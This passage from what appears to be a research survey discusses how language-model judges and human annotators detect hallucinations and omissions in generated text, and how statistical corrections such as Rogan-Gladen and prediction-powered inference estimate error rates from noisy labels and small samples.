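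Clinicians seem to be closer to the lenient standard. Two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the study, reviewed a mix of confirmed errors and 13 that the panel had rated as important but rejected. They judged all 13 to be genuine. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 errors they saw, so they may tend to agree with whatever somebody has flagged. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine and agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a coefficient of 0.24, on a scale similar to kappa).

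This makes it hard to compare studies by the share of errors that are omissions. Omissions made up 23% of errors in this study and between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits by human reviewers. Both the products and the standards for counting omissions differed, and a panel that rejects most suspected omissions will report a small share. The difference is smaller when studies are compared by the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found a confirmed omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in an earlier pilot reported one in 18% of 356 notes that they had checked themselves.

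Written criteria make judgements of importance more consistent. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade facts from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. Without written criteria, two models agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With criteria, a different pair of models grading more facts reached 0.66, so the criteria may not explain the whole increase. A physician who graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades gave the same grade to 14 and was one grade away on the other six.

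Notes written by clinicians are also unreliable as a standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them, from two public collections, with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions are probably real oversights, but the comparison may also be too strict, since none of the notes passed it. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of facts include more than a clinician would normally write.

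### Whether language models notice absent content

Testing whether a model notices missing text doesn't require judging how important that text is. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F-measure of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code.

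Inserted lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter to the poems and the code, the three models they tested had F-measures of about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line from Harry Potter is conspicuous in code even to someone who hasn't seen the original, while a poem that is missing a line can still look normal.

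Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate each position in a text to others. Deleted text has no position, so a model has nothing to attend to. In support, they report that putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised the average F-measure from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also show where to look and how many lines are missing, which would help any reader.

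These models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model that can run code could solve the task by writing a simple program to compare the two files line by line. This would not work for a summary, which rewords the source.

Fox and colleagues created faulty clinical notes for their benchmark by removing, adding or altering a known fact. A GPT language model without reasoning then judged the faulty notes and the originals in eight ways. The judge would score 1 if it rated every faulty note below its original, and 0.5 if it guessed. The eight scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

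*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found the same weakness as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. It compares language models with clinicians on whether a medical chatbot's answer is complete. On one of its two datasets, the models separated complete from incomplete answers with scores between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is again chance. Nobody had deleted anything from these answers, so the weakness is not limited to artificial omissions. The task is harder in one respect, because the judge has no transcript and has to know what a complete answer would contain.

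People may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the other errors. The texts and the task differed from those given to the models, so the comparison is rough.

### Replacing an open question with a list of checks

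A reader can check each statement in a summary by looking for support in the source. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the source contains, decide which parts the summary needed, and check whether each of those parts appears anywhere in the summary, in any wording. A judge who is asked only "Is anything missing?" has to do all of this without guidance.

Fox and colleagues therefore tried methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The table compares these methods with judges that received only the open question.

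| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Error-free notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List of about 62 facts, flag if any is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Graded list, flag if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Graded list, flag if a critical or supporting fact is missing | 59.0% | 35.7% |
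| One prompt that lists and checks the facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A list is not enough without a judgement of how important each fact is. The third method flags nearly every note, because no real note includes everything in the transcript. With the graded lists, counting supporting facts as well as critical ones more than doubles the omissions found, but it also flags over a third of the notes that had nothing wrong with them.

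A further experiment separated the effect of having the list from that of checking each fact. On a subset of the notes, a judge asked the open question scored 0.57 at distinguishing notes with an omission from their originals. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.79. Reasoning without a list raised the score from 0.57 to 0.67.

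The method with separate verdicts resembles how Fox and colleagues built the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. A simpler method with different prompts scored 0.80 on the same notes, which suggests that the resemblance is not the main reason for its performance. How poorly the open question works also varies between models. Without being told to list anything, a Gemini judge whose reasoning could not be switched off flagged about 20% of the notes that contained an omission and at most 4% of the error-free ones.

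In 57 of the 293 notes with a removed fact, the fact still appeared in full under another heading. The graded list of critical facts flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. If an omission is content that appears nowhere in the text, these notes have no omission and a judge is right to accept them, although Fox and colleagues treat the result as a failure of both methods. The single prompt found 80 of the 150 facts that had disappeared completely.

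On WebNLG, Priyanka and colleagues' DeepSeek judge was much better at finding missing triples than unsupported elaborations, which seems to contradict the finding that omissions are harder to detect. Omissions were probably easy to find there because the input graph is already a short list of facts, all of which the text must express. The judge doesn't have to extract the facts from a long conversation or decide which ones matter.

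## How far human annotators agree

Researchers score detectors against human labels, so a detector's score is less informative when the annotators disagree. Two annotators may disagree about whether a text contains an error, which words are wrong, or what type of error it is. Each question needs its own agreement figure, because annotators can agree on one and disagree on another.

In an item from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a model asked what the black sheep in a photograph is doing answers, in French, that it is grazing. Three annotators all found an error and chose the category "invention", which covers things not in the image. But one marked four short passages, another two longer ones, and the third the whole answer. In each pair of annotators, both had marked between 54% and 66% of the characters that at least one had marked.

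### Presence, position and type

In the Arabic corpus *HalluTruthQA-4K*, experts and reviewers reached a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 on its broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type. Their spans matched with an F-measure of 0.88. These figures are probably too high, because the reviewers were checking labels that the experts had already assigned, and approving a label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

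Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two people independently label each of nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and business descriptions for *RAGTruth*, a much larger project. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses and 78.8% of the spans, with no correction for chance. According to the final labels, 43% of the responses contained an error. Two annotators who each flagged 43% at random would agree on 51% of the responses, so 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. The same correction doesn't work for spans, because nobody can count the spans that both annotators left unmarked.

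Agreement on spans can be far lower. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) used 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short promotional texts about hotels, with two workers per text. The F-measure between the two was 0.34 when the source was a longer hotel description and 0.28 when it was a shorter one. These scores fell to 0.20 and 0.11 when the error type also had to match.

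Careless work partly explains this result, since only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts from the hotel-booking company reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the description.

Careful annotators also choose different boundaries for the same error. *Enoki* (2026) notes that people often mark the whole phrase containing an error instead of only the wrong words. Thomson and Reiter found that one annotator marked "Boston Celtics" where another marked "the Boston Celtics", and they merged such cases by hand.

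The three annotators of Thomson and Reiter's basketball reports reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.79 on error type. The table covers the 397 errors for which at least two annotators chose the same type. Another 21 errors had no majority type.

| Majority type | Errors | All three agreed | Third annotator gave another type or none | Third annotator marked no error |
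|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 18 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 9 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 24 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Not checkable or other | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third annotator failed to mark an error in 103 cases and disagreed about its type in only 57. Thomson and Reiter examined the unmarked cases and concluded that most were real errors the annotator had overlooked. The published counts reproduce the kappa of 0.79 if one excludes the unmarked cases. If a missed error counts as a disagreement, kappa falls to about 0.58.

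Even this lower figure overstates agreement. Thomson and Reiter first corrected labels that broke their guidelines, such as a wrong weekday classed as a word error instead of a name error. They also left out everything that only one of the three annotators had marked.

### Omission or distortion

Faille and colleagues had all three students label the same 100 BART texts, choosing "mentioned", "not mentioned" or "distorted" for each entity. Cohen's kappa between pairs of students ranged from 0.56 to 0.69. Each kappa covers all three labels, so it doesn't show how often the students confused omissions with distortions, or either with correct mentions.

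Faille and colleagues did not define a threshold between omission and distortion but left the decision to the students, which led to inconsistencies. In the first of their two examples, the graph contains the fact that NASA selected the astronaut Alan Shepard in 1959. BART wrote that he graduated in 1957 and "was selected by NASA the same year". One annotator labelled 1959 as mentioned. The annotator of a nearly identical text, which had "hired" instead of "selected", labelled it as distorted. The second label seems right, since "the same year" can only mean 1957. The first annotator may have noticed that the text gave a year for the selection without working out which one.

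The other example is about a building, the GMA Network Center. One text mentions the company GMA Network but no building, and the annotator labelled the entity as omitted. Another text about the same company ends with "It is located inside GMA Center", and the annotator labelled the entity as distorted. Both labels are defensible, because the first text doesn't mention the building and the second gives an incomplete name for it.

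A third annotator could reasonably have accepted "GMA Center" as a correct mention. Faille and colleagues write that they told the students to treat the partial omission of an entity as a distortion, yet their instructions accept "Appleton" for "Appleton, Wisconsin". Huidrom and Belz's repair test is also hard to apply here, because "GMA Center" is an incomplete attempt to express the name, which makes it a substitution, but an editor would repair it by adding a word, as with an omission.

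If annotators differ only on whether an error is an omission or a distortion, the sum of the two counts stays the same and is more reliable than either count. A case like 1959 changes the sum as well, because only one annotator sees an error.

### Repeating the check of 100 disagreements

People may also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Huidrom and colleagues tested this in 2022 by repeating Dušek and Kasner's manual check of cases where their entailment detector disagreed with the reference label. Dušek and Kasner had each judged about half of the cases without written instructions, and had not recorded who judged which. Huidrom's team wrote instructions, then had the two original judges and two new ones each judge all 200 cases, 100 about restaurants and 100 from WebNLG. To imitate the original division of work, the team combined a random half of the verdicts from each member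 of a pair.

The table shows agreement on which label was right, measured with Fleiss' kappa, and on the causes of the error, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is a similar coefficient that can handle more than one label per item, which is needed because a case could have several causes.

| Sets of verdicts compared | Restaurants, which was right | WebNLG, which was right | Restaurants, causes | WebNLG, causes |
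|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Original and repeat by the same judges | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Original and new judges | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Repeat and new judges | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When Dušek and Kasner judged the WebNLG cases again, they matched the original verdicts in only half of them, while the new judges did so in 73%. In roughly half of the cases, the random selection would have compared one man's new verdict with the other's old one, so the lower figure doesn't mean that each man contradicted himself half of the time. Missing data may also have contributed, because the published counts include only 77 WebNLG verdicts from one of the original judges.

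The totals changed less than the individual judgments. Dušek and Kasner originally judged the detector right in 42 WebNLG cases, and the combined repeat gave 40, but many of the cases were different. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two people are applying the same standard.

The original conclusion about the restaurant data holds up better than the one about WebNLG. On the restaurant data, three of the four individual judges agreed with the original check that the detector was right more often than the reference. On WebNLG, the reference was ahead by 51 to 42 in the original check, but two of the four judges found the two almost equal.

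The causes assigned to the disagreements were the least reproducible part. Dušek and Kasner had attributed 7 WebNLG disagreements to a value written in a different format, while the four later judges attributed 1, 3, 26 and 0 to this cause. Huidrom and colleagues think more precise instructions and more training would probably have reduced the variation. The judges also differed in how well they knew the system and the data.

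### Rare errors and the rule for merging labels

When errors are rare, a high percentage of agreement can hide serious disagreement about which texts contain them. The table compares two cases in which two annotators agree on 94% of texts. In the first, each annotator marks 5% of the texts as faulty, and in the second, each marks 50%.

| | Each marks 5% | Each marks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the text | 2% | 47% |
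| Only one marks it | 6% | 6% |
| Neither marks it | 92% | 47% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the first case, most of the agreement is on correct texts, and 94% is only modestly above the 90.5% expected by chance. One might object that kappa is lower for the same rate of agreement when errors are rare, which isn't the annotators' fault. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* therefore uses a coefficient that sets chance agreement on the presence of an error at one half, however common errors are. This coefficient would give 0.88 in both cases.

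That coefficient is useful for comparing datasets with different error rates, but it would mislead someone who wants to count errors. When errors are rare, the two annotators agree on only a quarter of the texts that at least one of them marks, so the reported error rate depends mainly on how the researchers merge the labels. It is 2% if both annotators have to mark a text and 8% if one is enough. When errors are common, the same rules give 47% and 53%, a difference that would seldom matter.

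Thomson and Reiter took the majority label of three annotators. Niu and colleagues added a third review when two annotations differed considerably. Both procedures are sensible, but a disputed case is still doubtful after it gets a final label, and a reader who sees only the final rate can't tell how many cases were disputed.

### Errors that the first annotators miss

Besides disagreeing on some cases, annotators may all overlook the same error. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied this with 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They split each answer into sections at the line breaks. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then marked the sections that contained factual errors. The annotators had to check medical facts without an input document, which is harder than checking a text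 against a graph.

Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of their judgements, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. When at least one annotator in a pair marked an error, both did in only 13% of cases. Of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim and had at least two annotators, only six had an error marked by all of their annotators.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections. They selected 834 sections for adjudication, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. General practitioners reviewed all of these, as did a separate group of professional fact-checkers. The share of faulty sections depends heavily on whose decision counts:

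| Rule for counting a section as faulty | Share of sections |
|---|---|
| All first annotators marked an error | 0.3% |
| At least one of them did | 23% |
| Fact-checkers decided the selected sections | About 35% |
| Medical experts decided the selected sections | About 40% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 140 of the answers after being told to insert a factual error, so none of these is a natural error rate. The rows can still be compared because they describe almost the same sections.

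Judged against the medical experts' decisions, a single first annotator found only 21% of the faulty sections, though 87% of the sections they marked were faulty (the precision). The missed errors were not all trivial, as the medical experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgements on the selected sections.

The medical professionals among the first annotators marked fewer errors and had lower recall than the students and AI researchers. One possible reason is that Cecil and Freedman told only the students and researchers to consult at least one source, while the professionals could rely on memory.

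A good detector can look useless if it is judged against annotations that miss errors. GPT-5 had a precision of 2% against the sections on which all the first annotators agreed, but a precision of 90% and a recall of 71% against the medical experts' decisions. The comparison with the experts favours GPT-5 somewhat, because its own flags helped determine which sections they reviewed. Cecil and Freedman therefore also tested new runs whose flags nobody had adjudicated. GPT-5 had a median recall of 67% in these runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash 59%, both with a precision slightly above 80%. Both models still found far more of the known errors than a single human annotator.

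People notice even fewer errors when they judge an answer as a whole. The same annotators also rated each complete answer for accuracy on a three-point scale. Even when every section of a short answer was faulty, the most common rating was the highest.

Cecil and Freedman found the same problem when they applied the procedure to MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health in which experts had already labelled the errors. GPT-5 flagged 65 possible errors that the experts had not labelled, and medical reviewers confirmed 51 of them. Some of the 51 may fall outside what MedExpert was meant to record, such as a doubtful classification of a cheese as safe or unsafe during pregnancy. Others could matter to a patient, including an error about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

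### Clearer guidelines and narrower questions

Many published evaluations give too little information for readers to judge how reliable their labels are. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. They found that 27 gave no agreement figure, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers left out the figure because agreement was poor, in which case the published figures overstate how well annotators agree.

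The survey also found that only 46 evaluations described their annotation guidelines and only six provided examples for the annotators. Without these, readers can't tell whether low agreement comes from careless annotation or from gaps in the guidelines.

Written guidelines should help most with recurring questions, such as whether "Appleton" is enough for "Appleton, Wisconsin". Huidrom and colleagues recommend testing a first draft on real cases, revising it, and writing down whatever the annotators have agreed informally. But annotators don't always read the guidance they are given. Some of Thomson and Reiter's annotators took "frontcourt" to mean three basketball players and others two, which affected whether a sentence counted as an error. A glossary did not reliably fix this, because annotators who thought they knew the word might not look it up, and Thomson and Reiter dropped the glossary.

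Studies with detailed guidelines report high agreement, but their tasks are often easier too. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers per language received training and a protocol with examples, and reached an average kappa of 0.83. They also saw each altered text next to the original, which showed them what had changed. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers with verified correct ones and reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 for each of 17 models. Having a correct answer for comparison probably helped at least as much as the guidelines. For generation from RDF, this suggests asking annotators about one triple or entity at a time, with the data in view, instead of asking whether a text is faithful.

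### Rewriting instead of marking

Another approach is to have people correct the text and treat whatever they delete as the error. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, tried this on 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which other annotators had already marked the wrong spans. Forty participants rewrote the answers, producing four versions of each. The table shows the average number of tokens counted as wrong, depending on how many annotators had to agree.

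| Share of annotators required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

The choice of merging rule changes the count by a factor of more than six with span marking, but only 1.7 with rewriting. Liu and colleagues also report higher agreement per token with rewriting (0.756) than with span marking (0.462), and conclude that rewriting keeps annotators more focused.

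The comparison between these numbers is less clear than it looks. The participants who rewrote answers could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia. Up to six people marked each original answer, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. The agreement of 0.462 is also suspiciously low, because two people marking tokens at random at the same rate would agree at least half the time. Perhaps the calculation left out tokens that nobody marked, which would make span marking look worse than it was.

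Rewriting can also remove true text. One answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the prize, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer. Counting deleted tokens as hallucinations mislabels the whole sentence.

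Rewriting has an advantage for annotating omissions and distortions, because an insertion would reveal missing content and a replacement would reveal a distortion, much as in Huidrom and Belz's repair test. Liu and colleagues measured agreement only on deletions, so it is unknown whether people agree on what to insert.

### Adjudication and suggestions from models

Adjudicators also disagree. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts reviewed each of 114 sections and agreed on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05. Correct sections were rare in this sample because the researchers had selected sections that probably contained errors. Nearly all the agreement was therefore about errors, and the experts agreed only twice that a section was correct. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the sections they both reviewed. A single adjudicator's decision is better informed than a first label,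 but another adjudicator might well have decided differently.

Model suggestions help adjudicators find errors that people overlooked, but may also influence their decisions. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two adjudicators recheck summaries from two older datasets when GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. Both adjudicators were members of the research team and could see the models' reasons. They agreed with each other on 88% of 41 cases from one dataset and 83% of 100 cases from the other.

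When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators accepted 43 of 44 errors that the models had found in summaries labelled correct, but only 27 of 40 cases in which the models had judged a summary labelled faulty to be correct. The models may have been better at finding errors in summaries than at recognizing correct ones. But a specific, well-written reason for an error is also persuasive, and the adjudicators were relying on their own ideas of what counts as a hallucination.

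Cecil and Freedman reduced this risk by asking the medical experts for a first judgement before showing them any comments from GPT-5 or the human annotators. The experts initially found an error in 65% of cases, and in 85% after reading the comments. More than half of the increase came from cases where they had first said they needed to do more research, so the comments may have supplied information they lacked. In the other cases they had seen no error until one was pointed out, and most of the errors they then accepted were minor. Recording both judgements lets other researchers calculate the error rate with and without the influence of the comments.

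## Estimating error rates from noisy labels and small samples

Users of a detector often want to know what share of a system's texts contain an error. Human labels can be used to estimate this share directly, but there are usually too few for a precise estimate. A detector can label many more texts, but its systematic mistakes remain however many it labels. Statistical methods can combine the two kinds of labels, and several research groups applied such methods to language-model judges in 2025 and 2026. All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they don't count errors that the annotators overlook.

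### From flags to errors

Suppose that 5% of a system's texts contain an error, and that a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. (The DeepSeek judge in the study by Priyanka and colleagues had almost the same values on T5-large's texts.) Of 10,000 texts, 500 are faulty and 9,500 are correct. The detector flags 400 of the faulty texts and 950 of the correct ones. It therefore flags 1,350 texts, or 13.5% of the total, and only about 30% of those contain an error.

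A second system has errors in 10% of its texts. The detector flags 800 faulty texts and 900 correct ones, or 17% in total. The second system's true error rate is twice the first's, but the flagged rates of 17% and 13.5% make the difference look small.

The general relationship is:

flagged share = recall × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

With the values above, this comes to 10% plus 0.7 times the error rate. A system that makes no errors would still have 10% of its texts flagged, and each additional percentage point of real errors adds only 0.7 points. The factor 0.7 is recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags at random.

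Missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out in the share of texts flagged as faulty. In this example, they would cancel exactly if a third of the texts were faulty, and the flagged share would then be correct by coincidence. The flagged share is too high if fewer texts are faulty and too low if more are.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used 201 human labels to compare six ways of detecting recommended products and films that did not exist in a given catalogue. Ravikumar chose a detector by how well its mistakes cancelled out. The F-measure was a poor guide because a rule that accepted every title scored 0.78, while one of the real string matchers scored 0.76. The language model Ravikumar adopted made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so its estimate of the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. This balance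 depends on the base rate, so a detector that is nearly unbiased on one collection can be badly biased on another.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If recall and specificity are known, one can solve the equation for the error rate. Grouping the terms gives:

flagged share = (recall + specificity − 1) × error rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by J leaves:

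error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. For the first system, it gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.05, the true rate. In practice, recall and specificity are themselves estimates, and a small error in either can change the result a great deal.

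| Values used in the formula | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Recall 0.80, specificity 0.90 (correct) | 5.0% |
| Recall 0.80, specificity 0.88 | 2.2% |
| Recall 0.80, specificity 0.92 | 7.6% |
| Recall 0.70, specificity 0.90 | 5.8% |
| Recall 0.90, specificity 0.90 | 4.4% |

Specificity matters far more than recall here because 95% of the texts are correct. Being wrong about specificity by two points distorts the estimated error rate more than being wrong about recall by ten, and a small sample can easily put specificity off by two points. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 texts, 190 of which are correct, and the detector's true specificity is 0.90. On average the detector flags 19 of the 190 correct texts, but in about one sample in five it flags 23 or more. With 23 false alarms, the measured specificity is 0.88.

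Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about recall and specificity. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + θ² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the flagged share among n texts with automatic labels, θ is the error rate, and R and S are recall and specificity, measured on m₁ faulty and m₀ correct texts. With 10,000 automatic labels and 200 human ones (10 faulty, 190 correct), the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the interval for the corrected estimate of 5% runs from below zero to about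 11%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for almost 90% of the variance, so labelling another million texts automatically would hardly narrow the interval.

The estimate can also be negative. This happens whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-alarm rate, as it was for three of the four recommenders that Ravikumar tested on a film catalogue. The judge had wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled films that were in the catalogue, which implies a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, but it had flagged only 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0% of the three models' recommendations. That one error was enough to make all three corrected rates negative. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates more generally to the small number of labels, since only three of the labelled films were outside the catalogue.

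*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applies the same correction to a classifier with a specificity of 91/94 and sets any negative rate to zero. A corrected rate of zero therefore means only that the true rate is too low for the classifier to measure.

### Why a correction may not transfer between systems

Lee and colleagues show that a detector's recall and specificity can be measured once and used for every system, even if the systems have different error rates, provided that recall and specificity stay the same from one system to the next. In the example, the second system has 17% of its texts flagged and gets a corrected rate of exactly 10%.

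There are good reasons to doubt that recall and specificity stay the same across systems. A detector's recall is an average over different kinds of error. If it finds 90% of omissions but only 10% of additions, its recall is 0.82 on a system whose errors are 90% omissions and 0.18 on one whose errors are 90% additions. Specificity changes with wording. Dušek and Kasner's entailment detector wrongly flagged correct texts far more often when people had written them. In the worked example, a specificity of 0.86 instead of 0.90 on the better system's texts would raise its flagged share to 17.3%, making that system look slightly worse than the one with twice as many errors.

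Correcting a judge's results on one system with recall and specificity measured on another can fail badly. In the data from Priyanka and colleagues, the DeepSeek judge did fairly well on T5-large but missed nearly all of Nemotron-3-Ultra's faulty texts and flagged only 5% of its output. Correcting this 5% with the recall and specificity from T5-large gives an error rate of −7%, while the human annotator found errors in 8% of the texts.

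*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in comparisons between two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam-style questions with known answers, and a language model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the difference in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen) in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
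|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids the false confidence, but it requires human labels for each one, and here the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

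Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with its interval before sharing a calibration. A difference clearly away from zero is a reason not to share, but an interval that includes zero does not show that sharing is safe. In the mathematics results, the interval included zero and the shared correction still gave the wrong model a confident lead.

### Prediction-powered inference

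A different approach avoids estimating recall and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many automatic labels with a few human ones in three steps:

1. Run the detector on all the texts and calculate the flagged share.
2. Have people label a random sample, and calculate the average difference between the human label and the automatic one (counting an error as 1 and no error as 0).
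3. Add this average difference to the flagged share.

For the first system, the detector flags 13.5% of texts. In a typical sample of 200 texts, people find 10 errors while the detector flags 27 texts, so the average difference is (10 − 27)/200, or −8.5 percentage points. Adding this to 13.5% gives an estimated error rate of 5%.

This estimate is correct on average, however bad the detector is, as long as the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts being evaluated. Labelling only flagged texts would break this condition. The sample also has to come from the system being evaluated. Applying the difference of −8.5% to the second system would give 17% − 8.5% = 8.5%, although its true error rate is 10%. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan-Gladen correction can handle such a change in the base rate.

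The method is correct on average, but it can still be imprecise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for several estimators. In the worked example, the 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Adding the detector's labels through the plain version of prediction-powered inference raises it to 2.2 points.

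The reason is that the detector's mistakes are more common than the errors it is meant to detect. It mislabels 10.5% of the texts (1% are missed errors and 9.5% are false alarms), while only 5% of the texts are faulty. The average difference between human and automatic labels therefore varies more from sample to sample than the average human label does. When errors are this rare, the plain version helps only if the detector labels at least roughly 95% of all texts correctly.

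Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this problem by giving the automatic labels a weight, λ:

error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all texts − flagged share of the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the detector, and a weight of 1 gives the plain version. The best weight in the example is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. The next table shows all four methods on the typical sample and on the less lucky one, where the detector raised 23 false alarms instead of 19. In each sample, people found 10 errors and the detector flagged 8 of them.

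| Method | Typical sample | 23 false alarms | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.0% | 2.1% | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 5.0% | 4.4% | 1.4 |

The human estimate can also be wrong by chance, for example if the sample contains 6 or 14 faulty texts. The weighted version is slightly more accurate because the share of flagged texts in the sample gives some indication of how unusual the sample is. The improvement is equivalent to having 250 human labels instead of 200.

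A better detector would help more, but only if its specificity improved. Raising specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 would lower the standard error from 1.4 to 0.9 points, the equivalent of about 540 human labels, while raising recall from 0.80 to 1 would lower it only to 1.3. A detector that seldom raises false alarms is therefore the better choice for counting rare errors, even if it misses some, though someone who wants to find and repair errors might prefer one that misses fewer.

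### Results with language-model judges

Researchers corrected automatic metrics with small human samples before language models were used as judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a similar weighted estimate for summaries and answers to questions, and saved only 7–13% of the cost of human evaluation. They show that the saving depends on the correlation between the automatic and human scores for individual texts. Halving the number of human labels requires a correlation of at least 0.71, even if the human labels contain no noise. In the worked example the correlation is 0.45.

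Noise in the human labels reduces the saving further, because no automatic metric can predict that noise. Chaganty and colleagues reduced it by having people edit a summary to improve it and measuring how much they changed, instead of using a rating scale. This cut the variance between annotators to about a third.

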